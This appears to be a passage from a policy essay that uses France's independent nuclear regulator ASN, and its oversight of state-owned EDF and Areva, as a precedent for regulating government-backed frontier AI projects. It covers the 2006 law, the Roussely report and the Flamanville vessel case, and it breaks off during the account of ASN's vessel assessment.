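# Independent safety regulation of state-owned technology firms: France's nuclear regulator as a precedent for national AI projects

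## The state as owner and regulator, and the French institutions

Most of France's electricity comes from nuclear reactors, all run by one company, Électricité de France (EDF). The French state owns EDF and also makes the safety rules that the company has to follow. Since 2006, a nuclear safety authority that takes no orders from ministers, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), has enforced those rules. It was renamed ASNR on 1 January 2025, when it absorbed the public institute that had supplied its technical assessments.

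France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN, oversees EDF, a state-owned champion. A government owns or controls such a firm and promotes it as a national leader in a strategic industry. This raises the question of whether a regulator can stop a firm that the state owns, funds and considers strategic. The same question applies to frontier AI developers, the companies and agencies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A national AI project is frontier AI development that a government owns, directs, or funds so heavily that it shares in success and failure. Its safety overseer would be in much the same position as ASN has been for twenty years. France is a useful precedent because its law specifies who may stop what, and because ASN has several times decided against the state's interests as owner.

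### The state's roles

A state that owns its nuclear operator (the firm or agency that runs an installation and is legally responsible for its safety) has at least five roles. As owner, it takes the dividends and covers the losses. As promoter, it wants the industry to grow and to sell reactors abroad. It is a customer in the broad sense that its hospitals, railways and ministries need the power. It also makes the safety rules and enforces them.

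André-Claude Lacoste, ASN's first chairman, thought combining several roles was a problem in itself. At a hearing in February 2011, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires économiques* (2011), he compared energy with health, where one ministry provides care, sets prices and approves medicines. In energy, he preferred to separate the functions and make ASN answerable primarily for safety. He said this would make trade-offs between safety and other aims visible to people, though it would not eliminate them.

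These roles create the owner's conflict, in which the state that enforces safety rules also gains or loses money and prestige with the firm it regulates. This differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates, usually because it depends on them for information or shares their outlook, or because its staff hope to work for them. The owner's conflict works through the government. It can weaken safety enforcement even where every inspector distrusts the company, because the minister who loses by a shutdown may also appoint the inspectors' chief or set their budget. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Banning inspectors from taking jobs in industry helps against capture but does not change a finance minister's interest in the firm's success.

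ASN is exposed to both. When it began work, it oversaw 58 power reactors, all of them EDF's, along with 16 fuel-cycle and 61 research facilities (World Nuclear News, *France's new safety authority begins work*, 2007). The political scientist Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, notes a suggestion in the literature that the danger of capture varies with the number of institutions a regulator oversees, and EDF is the only one ASN oversees for power reactors.

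France's dependence on EDF's reactors is easily mistaken for a conflict of interest created by state ownership. The reactors follow a few standard designs, so a fault in one may be a fault in many. Lacoste told the Assemblée nationale about filters that might have clogged in an emergency, when reactors would need to recirculate leaking cooling water. Two companies, Westinghouse and the French firm Areva, could do the repairs. ASN forced EDF to find a third, Mitsubishi, and to present the fastest repair plan it could. The work still took five to seven years, and the reactors kept running because ASN judged that the fault did not justify closing them. ASN would have faced the same dilemma if a private company had owned the reactors, so its caution towards EDF is not, by itself, evidence that the state's interests as owner influenced regulation.

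### What ownership might do to regulation

In a 1977 essay in the archive of National Affairs, *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal were pessimistic about one government agency's ability to change the behaviour of another. Koppell sets out the four obstacles they saw. First, a regulator cannot cut off another agency's funds. Second, the agency has its own goals, which compete with the rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, which Wilson and Rachal attributed to its mission of supplying cheap electricity. Third, the regulator has no control over the agency's budget, staff or structure. Fourth, the agency can call on allies elsewhere in government, while the courts, in the American constitutional tradition, are reluctant to settle disputes within the executive.

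Konisky and Teodoro (2015) turned this sort of reasoning into a testable theory. They predict that public agencies will comply less than similar private firms, and that regulators will enforce less vigorously against them because enforcement against another public body achieves less and is politically harder for the regulator.

Fines, the penalty regulators use most freely, have the least force against a state-owned company like EDF. If the state owns 87% of a company and fines it €1 million, the treasury collects €1 million and the state's shares lose about €870,000 in value, leaving taxes aside. At full ownership the two sums cancel out. The fine may still embarrass the managers and upset their budget, but it does not make the state poorer. A closure has real force, but it also hurts the government, because the treasury loses its share of the revenue and ministers have to answer for the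 lost electricity and jobs.

A ministry that learns of a defect as shareholder also has reasons to keep it quiet, and in the nuclear industry it can often cite defence or commercial confidentiality to justify doing so. The deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut (1998) remarked in his report to the prime minister, *Le système français de radioprotection, de contrôle et de sécurité nucléaire*, that nuclear matters were conspicuously absent from statute and from parliamentary control.

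State ownership could also make firms safer. Managers who do not have to satisfy private shareholders may find it easier to spend on safety. A government can order a firm it owns to make a repair without waiting for a court. It also cannot walk away from an accident as the shareholders of a bankrupt company can, which ought to make it careful. These arguments are plausible, but the Tennessee Valley case weakens the first, because pressure to keep power cheap can crowd out safety just as pressure to pay dividends can. A minister with direct control could also order a plant to delay a repair and keep running until after the winter.

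Koppell was unconvinced by Wilson and Rachal because all their examples were public bodies, so they had not shown that private firms are any easier to regulate. Agencies that could withhold money from private hospitals, for example, seldom dare to. His pilot study, which coded existing case studies, found no dramatic difference between the regulation of public and private institutions, apart from a distinct culture and a different degree of involvement by the courts. The sample was small and he admits that the coding was subjective, so this is weak evidence. But Wilson and Rachal's four obstacles can be reduced. In France, for instance, an administrative court can hear a dispute between EDF and its regulator, which removes much of the fourth obstacle.

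### EDF, Areva, the CEA and IRSN

The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), a state research body with civil and military work, dates from 1945. Parliament nationalised the electricity industry in 1946 and created EDF, which remained a wholly public body until a 2004 law turned it into a company with share capital. The government floated a minority of the shares in 2005. At the 2011 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, one deputy said the state had held 87% of EDF just before the safety authority gained its independence. The government finished buying out the other shareholders in June 2023, which returned EDF to full state ownership.

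The state created Areva in 2001 by combining Framatome, which built reactors, with Cogema, which handled nuclear fuel. The state owned most of the group, largely through the CEA, a public research body that ran its own reactors. The CEA was therefore the main shareholder in the country's reactor builder, and until 2002 it also housed the experts who advised the safety regulator.

Le Déaut thought this last arrangement indefensible, writing that a safety expert cannot depend on an operator or on a large research organisation that promotes nuclear power. The government acted on this point in 2002 when, according to a history published by ASN, it merged the CEA's safety institute with the national office for radiation protection to form the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), a public institution independent of the CEA. IRSN supplied ASN's technical assessments until the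 2025 merger, which ASNR's *Les principes de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* traces to a law of May 2024.

### The 2006 law

Before 2006 the regulator was a directorate under the ministers for health, the environment and industry. The Sénat's report on the bill found that nuclear oversight had almost no basis in legislation. Le Déaut had counted six ministries involved in the system, and the health ministry had two people to handle all its radiation-protection files. He wrote that the inspectors were almost completely independent in practice, but that their independence was not written into law, so the public had reason to suspect that they served the industry.

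He proposed leaving the major choices to elected politicians and giving safety decisions to an authority independent of both the operators and the government. When critics complained that this would gradually weaken the state's authority, he answered that divided responsibilities already caused conflict between ministries and delayed decisions.

Parliament adopted much of that plan eight years later. *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (2006), published in the Journal officiel de la République française, makes ASN an independent administrative authority, a public body that acts for the state but takes no orders from ministers. Lacoste described it as "un morceau d'État qui ne rapporte pas au Gouvernement" (a piece of the state that does not report to the government). He conceded that lawyers might find this description crude, but it is accurate. ASN's chairman can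 go to court in the name of the state, and when a deputy asked in 2011 whether a government commissioner sat in on ASN's meetings, Lacoste replied that this would be a bad idea.

Five commissioners run the authority. The President of the Republic chooses three, including the chairman, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament choose one each. Commissioners serve full time for six years and cannot be reappointed, so they don't have to please the government to win a second term. The law makes an exception for anyone who has served two years or less, which mattered mostly at the start, when some members drew short terms by lot. Commissioners may not hold another job or elected office, must declare their interests from the previous five years, and may not take instructions from anyone.

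Commissioners are difficult to remove. The commission can record by majority vote that a member has resigned or can no longer serve, and it can dismiss a member for a serious breach of duty. The President of the Republic can also dismiss a member for a serious breach, and article 10 does not require the commission's agreement. This power is the weakest point in the commissioners' protection, since the articles on their status do not define how serious a breach has to be.

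The state funds ASN, which proposes the sum it needs to the government. ASN also assesses the tax that nuclear operators pay, but on the state's behalf, and the law does not reserve the proceeds for ASN. The 2006 law gave ASN only a right to be consulted on IRSN's budget, and only about the share that paid for IRSN's work for ASN.

ASN's inspectors can visit an installation at any time and copy any document they need. If they are refused entry, they can ask a judge to authorise it. ASN reported 1,868 inspections in 2022, across nuclear sites, transport, medicine, industry and research.

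When inspectors find that an operator has broken a condition, ASN first sends a formal notice with a deadline. If the operator misses the deadline, ASN hears its case and can then make it deposit the cost of the repairs with a public accountant, have the work done at the operator's expense, or suspend the installation. The operator must keep paying its staff during a suspension, so the regulator doesn't have to weigh a safety order against the wages of several hundred people.

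Fines were the weakest tool in the original law. ASN could not impose them, but a criminal court could. The maximum penalty for running an installation despite a stop order was €150,000 and three years in prison for an individual, or €1.5 million for a company. The court could add up to €15,000 for each day of delay in complying with its orders. An administrative route to fines came later. ANCCLI (2019), the national association of the local information committees around nuclear sites, described a decree, based partly on an ordinance of February 2016, that set out how a sanctions committee inside ASN would work. Whatever the amount, a fine on EDF still has the defect that the state bears the loss as owner and also receives the money.

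### What the government kept

The law hands over less than the word "independent" might suggest. It divides the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who takes it | Part left to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the creation of an installation | Government, by decree | ASN gives an opinion, after which the government may still decide otherwise |
| Let a finished installation start up | ASN | The government's decree sets the deadline for start-up |
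| Set general safety rules | Ministers, by order | ASN gives an opinion |
| Add technical rules to them | ASN | Ministers must approve |
| Suspend an installation that poses grave risks | Ministers | ASN gives an opinion, except in an emergency |
| Suspend an installation that poses grave and imminent risks | ASN | ASN informs ministers at once |
| Suspend an operator that ignores a formal notice | ASN | Ministers can object, except in an emergency |
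| Order permanent closure and dismantling on safety grounds | Government, by decree | ASN gives an opinion |

Ministers have fifteen days to block a suspension that follows a formal notice, or a month if they ask for it. They must publish their reasons for objecting, and the suspension stands if they do nothing. This veto is awkward to use because a minister has to argue publicly that a reactor should keep running when the safety authority wants it shut down.

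The other is the distinction between grave risks and grave and imminent ones. ASN can act alone only on the latter. If its engineers come to believe that an ageing component is dangerous over the next decade, but EDF has broken no rule, only ministers can suspend operation. ASN can work around this limit by ordering studies and safety measures whenever it sees a threat, or by imposing new requirements after the full safety review that every installation normally undergoes every ten years. An operator that fails to meet those requirements has broken a condition, which allows ASN to use the formal notice procedure. That procedure is slower, and ministers have the right to object.

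The government also approves the authority's internal rules, and if ASN does not give an opinion on a draft decree within two months, the law counts its silence as approval. Defence installations fall outside this system. The basic division of powers remains today. ASNR says it grants all authorisations for nuclear facilities except major ones, such as those for creation and decommissioning.

### How independent is independent enough?

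The lawyer Hubert Delzangles argues in *L'indépendance de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, des progrès à envisager* (2013) that the arrangement could be improved. He observes that a regulator can be more or less independent in its organisation and in the way it works, and more or less independent of operators or of the government. How much independence it needs depends on the setting. Where the government holds a large part of the main operators, independence "has to be maximal", because any influence the government keeps over the regulator is also influence for the owner of the regulated firm. Delzangles also considers whether co-operation between national regulators strengthens a regulator's independence or puts it at risk.

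The core of this argument seems right. A minister's veto over safety orders might be a reasonable democratic check in a country with private reactors, but in France the veto belongs to a government with money in the reactor. The argument has limits, though, because someone has to appoint the commissioners and vote their budget, and, as Le Déaut insisted, elected politicians should decide whether a country has nuclear power at all. Bétaille, another French lawyer, also distinguishes independence from impartiality, the absence of prejudice. An authority can have either without the other, although independence generally makes impartiality more likely.

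If independence is a matter of degree, we need a way to measure it. Five tests are enough for the regulators of reactors, weapons sites and AI developers: how their leaders are appointed, how they are funded, what expertise they have, whether they can stop an operation, and what they publish.

Under the law of 2006, ASN does fairly well on who chooses the regulator's leaders and who can dismiss them. According to a report in the Assemblée nationale, a law of July 2010 also gave the parliamentary committee responsible for energy a say on the chairman's nomination. But few people know enough about reactors, and many of them have worked for the state. Lacoste had led the ministerial directorate that ASN replaced. When the head of Andra, the public agency for radioactive waste, was nominated as chairman in 2024, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale objected that the nominee had submitted the application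 for a deep waste repository that ASN was examining. The deputy likened this to approving the building permit for one's own house, but was objecting to the nominee's position, not his integrity.

A regulator's financial independence depends on who sets its budget and whether they can use it to punish the regulator for an unwelcome decision. Le Déaut wanted parliament to control the budget of the nuclear regulator, ASN, directly, but under the 2006 law ASN sends its request to the government. In 2023, ASN had its own budget of €71.6 million, and the state set aside another €85.1 million for the work IRSN did for it.

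That second figure shows why expertise should be tested separately. A regulator that cannot check an operator's calculations has to take them on trust, whatever its legal powers. Independent expertise is expensive, and the body that provides it has to defend its own budget. Late in 2010 the government planned to cut IRSN's subsidy by €30 million. A levy on operators eventually made up the sum. Lacoste told the Assemblée nationale that he rather welcomed this arrangement, provided it was transparent.

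Stop power is a regulator's legal power to halt an activity, or refuse to let it start, without a minister's consent. ASN has this power in full over the start-up of new installations and in cases of imminent danger. Its power over breaches of the rules is weaker, because ministers can object. A regulator may dare to do far less than the law allows when the country needs the electricity, so this test requires actual cases as well as statutes.

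Finally, publication determines whether outsiders can see what the regulator found and what the government did about it. The law requires ASN to publish the commission's opinions and decisions, subject to legal secrecy. ASN also chose to put its inspection letters online, about 2,000 a year by 2011. The reasons for its decisions were harder to find. At that year's hearing, a deputy complained that people ended up arguing about reasons they had imagined, and Lacoste promised to start publishing the IRSN opinion alongside each decision.

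## The export drive and the Roussely report, 2009 to 2011

In December 2009 Abu Dhabi chose a South Korean consortium, led by the utility Kepco, to build its first nuclear reactors. It rejected a French bid from Areva and the energy company GDF Suez, which EDF had joined late. The French group offered the EPR, a large reactor of Franco-German design that Areva was struggling to finish in Finland and EDF at Flamanville in Normandy. Because France planned to keep its old reactors running for longer, it expected to build few new ones at home, and the industry's growth had to come from abroad. The state was the majority owner of Areva and EDF, the two companies that would deliver that growth.

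Some in government and industry blamed ASN's standards for the price of French reactors. François Roussely, who had run EDF from 1998 to 2004, made the same complaint in a review commissioned by President Nicolas Sarkozy. *Avenir de la filière française du nucléaire civil* (Roussely, 2010) proposed that the state take back part of the role it had given ASN four years earlier.

### Did safety rules lose the contract?

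Deputies questioned ASN in April 2010 at a hearing recorded in *Audition, ouverte à la presse, du Collège de l'Autorité de Sûreté Nucléaire* (2010), by OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Le Déaut asked about the claim that the French bidders had faced stricter safety standards than the Koreans. Christian Bataille said the Korean design belonged to an older generation that ASN no longer allowed anyone to build in France. A third deputy cited press reports that the Korean design cost half as much as an EPR.

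Lacoste accepted the price gap, which a study by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had also found, but he attributed it to South Korea's practice of building reactors in series. South Korea was building about one reactor a year. At its Kori site, four were running and four more were at different stages of construction. France was building the first reactor of a new model after fifteen or twenty years without starting one. He thought safety demands were at most a secondary cause.

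He gave no figures for this, and he was not a neutral witness. But he didn't criticise the Korean reactor, though that would have been the easy defence. He said ASN did not know the reactor's safety systems in detail and had no reason to think it a poor machine. The deputies who blamed unequal standards were therefore relying on a difference that nobody at the hearing had measured.

People closer to the bid mostly blamed other things. Several of them spoke at a December 2010 conference, recorded in Rencontres parlementaires sur l'énergie nucléaire's *Le nucléaire français* (2010). Thomas Branche, an energy ministry official, cited the reactor's price, the organisation of the consortium and the support from French institutions, though he warned that only the customer could be sure. Roussely said that Abu Dhabi had asked in writing for the Flamanville reactor with EDF as operator, and that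 EDF had replied that it was not interested and did not have the means. He blamed the state, which as EDF's shareholder could have imposed other priorities. This account suited his view that EDF should lead future bids, but it also reflected badly on his old company. If he was right, the state had failed as an owner, and some of its ministers and advisers were now blaming its regulator for the result.

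### "Two-speed" safety

ASN irritated the industry further in 2010 by publicly opposing "two-speed" nuclear safety, in which countries with experience would build to the latest standards at home and export less safe reactors to everyone else. ASN repeated the position in an editorial dated 1 March 2011. It argued that new reactors anywhere should take account of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a French company proposed to export a design that fell short, ASN would say openly that the design could not be built in France.

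ASN had no power to forbid an export, and Lacoste did not claim otherwise. He expected the buyer's regulator to ask ASN about the reactor, and ASN to answer. An unfavourable answer could hurt the seller nearly as much as a ban, because a country buying its first reactor has little experience with which to question the judgment of the seller's regulator. ASN had also said publicly that countries new to nuclear power, including some that France was courting as customers, needed ten to fifteen years of preparation before they could consider building a plant.

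Roussely wrote that intervening in export bids was not part of ASN's mission. At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 2 February 2011, the deputy Frédérique Massat quoted an unnamed minister as saying that ASN overstepped its role by opposing the export of any reactor but the EPR. In the minister's view, ASN should approve files and stay out of nuclear policy.

ASN instead set safety objectives that any design could try to meet, though in practice the difference was small. European regulators had agreed on objectives through their association, WENRA, and Lacoste acknowledged that these were close to the EPR's. Areva and Mitsubishi were developing a smaller reactor, the Atmea 1, but ASN had not yet approved its safety options.

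Still, Lacoste seems to have been within his role, because telling a foreign regulator what French rules allow is different from deciding what France may sell. Keeping quiet to protect a sale would have served the state's interests as owner.

### What Roussely proposed

The government published only a 23-page synthesis of Roussely's report, dated 16 June 2010. Lacoste told deputies in February 2011 that he had read only the synthesis and had not attended any meeting about what to do with the report.

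Most of the fifteen main recommendations concern the organisation of the industry, such as creating an energy ministry, giving EDF the lead on new plants and offering foreign buyers more than one model. Safety regulation takes up about a page. Roussely argued that the acceptable level of nuclear risk is a question for society, which politicians should answer, and that safety demands could not reasonably keep growing indefinitely. He wanted a working group, under the state's responsibility, to reconcile these demands with economic constraints. He also wanted the state to reach a balanced understanding with ASN and reassert a sovereign role that it "should not abandon to an independent authority".

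He added that minor events should not cast suspicion on a whole technology. At the OPECST hearing, the deputy Claude Gatignol had given the example of Flamanville, where builders left 64 of nearly 4,000 steel pins out of the concrete reinforcement and work stopped for more than three weeks amid bad headlines. Lacoste agreed that the missing pins were not dangerous in themselves. ASN had halted work because the omission showed that EDF and its contractor Bouygues were not controlling the quality of construction.

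Roussely reported that the experts he consulted unanimously rejected "low cost" models whose price depended on lower safety, and he wanted engineers to simplify the EPR without making it less safe. His eighth recommendation was to "re-examine and reaffirm" ASN's mission under the 2006 law, which could mean anything from a new statute to a statement of support.

*Nucléaire : Sacrifier la sûreté au profit de la rentabilité* (2010), by the campaign group Greenpeace France, presents the Roussely report as an attempt to weaken ASN, but it quotes the recommendation without the word "reaffirm". Its main objection is stronger. A state-led working group would have let the state, as the main shareholder in EDF and Areva, weigh the safety of their reactors against the cost. Roussely's synthesis contains no safeguard against this.

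He also proposed that IRSN compile France's safety provisions and promote them abroad so that manufacturers could cite them in their bids. This might have helped foreign regulators, but it would also have given the regulator's own experts a part in selling reactors.

### The case against ever-rising demands

The economic argument would hold even without the Abu Dhabi case, because safety features cost money. Roussely thought the EPR's complexity was certainly a handicap, and attributed that complexity to the reactor's size, containment building, duplicated safety systems and core catcher, a structure meant to hold molten fuel after a meltdown. As a design improves, each new layer of protection tends to guard against a rarer accident than the last, but may cost just as much. If strict rules price French reactors out of the market, a buyer may choose a less protected design or burn gas instead,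 which could leave the world less safe.

Differences in national regulation also raise costs. The EPRs in Finland and France were not identical, and Roussely told the Rencontres parlementaires sur l'énergie nucléaire that nuclear regulators should coordinate, as aviation regulators do, so that a manufacturer would not have to certify its product again in every country. He also cited complaints from the United States that regulators had piled up requirements without always considering the cost.

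The largest sums were at stake in France itself. EDF wanted to run its reactors beyond forty years, perhaps to sixty. At the same conference Luc Poyer, head of the German utility E.ON's French business, estimated that extending reactors' lives would cost about €500 million each, or €30 billion for the French fleet. Roussely recommended extending operation to sixty years "at constant safety". ASN intended to judge any extension past forty years against the safety objectives of the EPR.

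In response, Lacoste told the Assemblée nationale that French rules already required operators to reduce risk as far as possible "in economically acceptable conditions". He said an old reactor did not have to be as safe as an EPR, only to come as close as was reasonable and affordable, and he was open to cheaper ways of meeting the same objectives. But he thought EDF should spend much of the extra profit from running its existing reactors longer on safety improvements.

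He also cited an expensive demand that had proved worthwhile. In the early 1990s a fault appeared in the lids of French reactor vessels, and the regulator made EDF replace them gradually. He said the Americans had preferred to pretend the problem was purely French. About ten years later, the lid of an American reactor was nearly pierced.

One good decision does not show that all of ASN's demands were worth their cost. Neither man estimated how much any particular ASN requirement added to the price of an EPR, or how much risk it removed. Roussely had a good case for common international standards and for an open debate about cost. Parliament or the regulator could have led that debate, and his argument did not require the ministries that owned the reactors to lead it.

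### The hearing of February 2011

The chairman of the committee, Serge Poignant, opened the hearing by reading Roussely's criticisms to Lacoste and asking whether ASN's standards put French industry at a disadvantage. Another deputy recalled that Henri Proglio, then head of EDF, had suggested to the committee a week earlier that the standards were too demanding. Complaints had now come from the head of EDF, the minister and the President's chosen adviser. This put pressure on ASN, but nobody at the hearing said it had been ordered to change a decision.

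Massat also raised the planned cut to IRSN's budget, which she put at 12%, and the levy on operators that was to replace the money. There is little evidence that the plan was a punishment, although it came five months after Roussely's report. A shortage of public money explains it just as well, and ASN soon argued for extending the levy to all nuclear safety oversight.

The deputies who defended ASN had different reasons. Jean Dionis du Séjour said his centrist group had always favoured independent authorities, particularly where the state was both regulator and shareholder. François Brottes, speaking for the Socialists, stressed that a left-wing government had prepared ASN's statute and a right-wing one had passed it. He called ASN's conduct fairly exemplary and asked whether the law had gaps that parliament should fill. This support mattered because ASN's mission was set out in a statute,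 which the President would need a parliamentary majority to change even if he took Roussely's advice.

Lacoste thought friction with the operators was part of the regulator's job. He said that if the operators ever all praised ASN, the deputies should consider replacing it.

Massat asked about electricity prices, through which the state could affect safety less visibly. A new law required EDF to sell some of its nuclear power to competitors at a regulated price. Proglio had said that this power cost €46 per megawatt-hour to produce and that selling it at €42 would cost EDF €10 billion over four years. Lacoste answered that operators needed enough money to meet their responsibilities, and that plants should close if their operators did not have it. ASN had had no contact with the commission working on the price.

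He also reminded the deputies that France had come close to disaster before. Part of a reactor core melted at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in 1980, an accident he said everyone had forgotten, and floodwater entered the Blayais plant in 1999.

### What changed, and the effect of Fukushima

The government acted on the industrial recommendations in Roussely's report. On 27 July 2010 the Nuclear Policy Council, which the President chairs, called for a partnership between EDF and Areva, backed EDF's role as lead engineer and supported certification of the Atmea 1. Branche mentioned no change to ASN when he described these decisions in December.

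ASN's powers were intact in March 2011, and the government had decided to also make it responsible for protecting radioactive sources against theft and sabotage. ASN accepted on condition that it received the necessary resources and could apply its usual rules on publication.

On 11 March 2011, ten days after ASN's editorial, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three of its reactors melted down. Prime Minister François Fillon asked ASN to examine how French plants would withstand similar events. After this review, ASN again increased its safety demands, requiring emergency equipment that could survive more extreme floods and earthquakes than the plants were originally designed for.

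The government had held the Roussely report for almost nine months before the Fukushima accident without taking any power away from ASN, so the dates don't support the view that the accident saved ASN's independence. The need for a new law and the support for ASN on both sides of parliament probably protected it during that time. Fukushima then made it much harder to revive the idea of taking powers away from ASN. Later changes to its enforcement powers, including the administrative fines that followed the 2016 ordinance, strengthened it.

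## The Flamanville reactor vessel and the rescue of Areva, 2015 to 2018

In April 2015 ASN announced that two large steel parts of the EPR under construction at Flamanville contained too much carbon. Areva, a state-owned company, had made them, and it was losing so much money that the government had to rescue it. In July EDF, also state-owned, agreed to buy most of Areva's reactor business. ASN took more than three years to decide whether EDF could use the parts, and for some of that time the rescue seemed to depend on its decision.

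### Too much carbon in the steel

A reactor vessel is a thick-walled steel container that holds the nuclear fuel and the hot, pressurised water around it. A dome closes each end. Workers remove the upper dome, called the closure head, to change the fuel, but the lower dome is permanently welded in place.

Areva's Creusot Forge plant made both domes from 156-tonne ingots. According to *Précisions techniques sur les anomalies de fabrication de la cuve de l'EPR* (2015), the forge flattened each ingot into a disc about 450 millimetres thick, heat-treated it and pressed it into a dome. The ends of such an ingot naturally contain too much carbon, and the forge is supposed to remove them. According to ASN's *Anomalie de la cuve du réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2017), it removed too little, which left a carbon-rich zone in the middle of each dome. IRSN's *Note relative à l'examen de l'aptitude au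 service* (2017) reports a carbon content of up to 0.32% in places, against an expected maximum of 0.22%.

Extra carbon makes steel harder but less tough, meaning less able to stop a crack from spreading. In brittle steel, a small crack can run through the whole part in an instant, which engineers call fast fracture. This is more likely if cold water suddenly hits the hot metal.

The quality of the steel matters more in the vessel than almost anywhere else in the plant. A reactor's emergency systems can deal with a broken pipe but not a broken vessel. The safety case instead treats a rupture as practically excluded, because the makers and the operator take exceptional care over design, manufacture and inspection. Laponche and Labrousse (2026), in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, conclude that the steel therefore has to be impeccable. They write for Global Chance, a French association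 critical of the nuclear industry.

The simplest remedy would have been to replace both domes, but the vessel was already in place. Areva had proposed destructive tests on this kind of dome to ASN in September 2012, but the bad results came only at the end of 2014, and nobody had stopped EDF from installing the vessel in the meantime. EDF could still order a new closure head, since the old one lifts off. Replacing the bottom would have meant cutting the vessel away from the main cooling pipes, lifting it out of its concrete pit and waiting for a new one. ASN gave no estimate of the cost or duration of this work in its eventual opinion.

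Laponche and Labrousse believe that Areva identified the anomaly as early as 2006, though they cite no document for that date. They report that ASN had warned EDF in 2005 of serious quality problems at Creusot Forge. ASN's own criticism of Areva was more limited. It found that metallurgists knew of the phenomenon, that techniques existed to eliminate the risk, and that Areva had not assessed the risk properly.

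### How the vessel became a condition of the rescue

According to the European Commission, Areva lost about €8 billion between 2013 and 2016. The government decided to break it up. The parent company, Areva SA, would keep the troubled EPR project at Olkiluoto in Finland. A new company, NewCo, would take over uranium mining and nuclear fuel. EDF would buy control of the rest of the reactor business, which Areva put into a company provisionally named New NP. The state would inject €4.5 billion. Reuters' *Areva says French state completes two billion euro capital increase* reports that €2 billion was for Areva SA and €2.5 billion for NewCo, with another €500 million for NewCo from two Japanese companies.

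European Union law required France to get the European Commission's approval for this aid. The Commission gave it on 10 January 2017, subject to two conditions in Article 2 of *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1021* (2017). One was that the Commission also clear EDF's purchase of New NP under its merger rules, which it did on 29 May, and the other concerned the vessel.

France could meet the vessel condition in either of two ways. ASN could conclude from the test programme that the parts were "not deemed unfit for use", or EDF could waive a condition in its own contract to buy New NP. That contract, signed in November 2016, made the purchase conditional on there being no anomalies in Flamanville's primary circuit, the loop of pressurised water that includes the vessel. If EDF told Areva that it was waiving this condition for the carbon, Article 2 would be satisfied without any conclusion from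 ASN.

The Commission wanted to be sure that Areva would leave the reactor business, because it had accepted the aid partly on the basis that Areva's departure would limit the distortion of competition. It had no responsibility for reactor safety, so a bad ruling on the vessel mattered to it only because the ruling might have allowed EDF to back out of buying New NP.

Most contemporary accounts left out the alternative. Areva's announcement of January 2017 described the vessel condition as a positive conclusion to ASN's tests, and World Nuclear News' *European Commission approves Areva restructuring plan* described it similarly. Readers could easily have concluded that the whole rescue depended on ASN's five commissioners.

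Even if ASN had still been undecided or had rejected the parts, EDF, which the state controlled, could in principle have waived the condition in the sale contract and released the €4.5 billion. In practice this would have been difficult. EDF still had private shareholders in 2017, and its directors would have struggled to explain why they were buying the manufacturer of a vessel that the regulator had just rejected. Waiving the condition would also have released only the money, since neither EDF nor the Commission could put the vessel into service without ASN's approval.

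The state also had money at risk before the condition was met. Areva could not wait for the aid, so the Commission approved a bridging loan of €3.3 billion from the French state. Areva SA's share was €2 billion, under an agreement signed on 3 February 2017. Figures in Areva's *Rapport complémentaire du conseil d'administration sur l'augmentation de capital* (2017) imply that by the end of June the group's debts exceeded its assets by roughly €2.7 billion. A ruling against the vessel would have left the state as a creditor of a firm that probably could not repay the €2 billion.

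### The two timetables

The main dates were as follows.

| Date | ASN and the vessel | The rescue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Areva proposes a way to show that the steel is tough enough | EDF agrees to take a majority of Areva's reactor business |
| December 2015 | ASN accepts the approach in principle, with reservations | |
| April 2016 | | France notifies the Commission of its plan |
| September 2016 | ASN asks Areva for more evidence | |
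| November 2016 | | EDF and Areva sign a sale contract, with a condition on the primary circuit |
| December 2016 | Areva submits its technical file | |
| January 2017 | | The Commission approves the aid and the bridging loan |
| 28 June 2017 | ASN issues a draft opinion that accepts the vessel on conditions | |
| 10 July 2017 | ASN opens a public consultation on the draft | |
| 12 July 2017 | | EDF lifts its condition on carbon, and the state recapitalises Areva SA |
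| 10 October 2017 | ASN issues its final opinion | |
| December 2017 | | EDF and Areva sign the final sale agreements |
| 9 October 2018 | ASN authorises the use of the vessel | |

In May 2017 Areva expected to wait until about October for ASN's decision, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva reactor business sale meets European rules*. On 12 July EDF's board waived the condition, which brought the money forward by three months. The same day, Areva's board recorded that France had met the Commission's terms, and the state paid for €2 billion of new shares by cancelling its loan. The public consultation had opened two days earlier and had two months left to run. It drew more than 13,000 comments, according to ASN's *Synthèse de la consultation du public*.

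So France used the alternative in Article 2 before ASN had reached a final view. ASN's provisional view still mattered. EDF (2017) announced that its decision followed the draft opinion of 28 June, and it kept its conditions on other anomalies in the primary circuit and on quality audits at three plants. Areva's *2017, a pivotal year* lists the draft opinion as the event that removed the obstacle, although the board's report relies on EDF's letter. ASN was probably under the most financial pressure at the time of the draft. By October Areva SA had its capital, so a refusal would have embarrassed everyone who had approved the payment but could no longer have stopped it.

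EDF waited for the final opinion before completing its purchase. It paid nearly €1.9 billion for 75.5% of New NP, a price that valued the whole company at €2.47 billion (EDF, *Signing of definitive binding agreements for the sale of AREVA NP's activities*, 2017). Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was to take 19.5% and the engineering firm Assystem 5%. Areva kept the Olkiluoto project and certain contracts for parts forged at Le Creusot, so those risks stayed with a company owned almost entirely by the state.

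The sale put the maker of the vessel and its operator in one group. TVO, the Finnish utility that had ordered Olkiluoto 3, complained that EDF would control reactor technology, fuel and services in a single company. New NP became Framatome. When it asked ASN in July 2018 for permission to put the vessel into service, EDF was both its main shareholder and its customer.

### What ASN decided

Fast fracture requires a flaw in the metal, a heavy enough load on it, and steel too brittle to stop the crack. Areva's case had to address all three, and ASN (2017) examined each in turn.

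Areva first inspected the domes at Flamanville and found no flaws large enough for its equipment to detect. An independent body watched the inspections on ASN's behalf.

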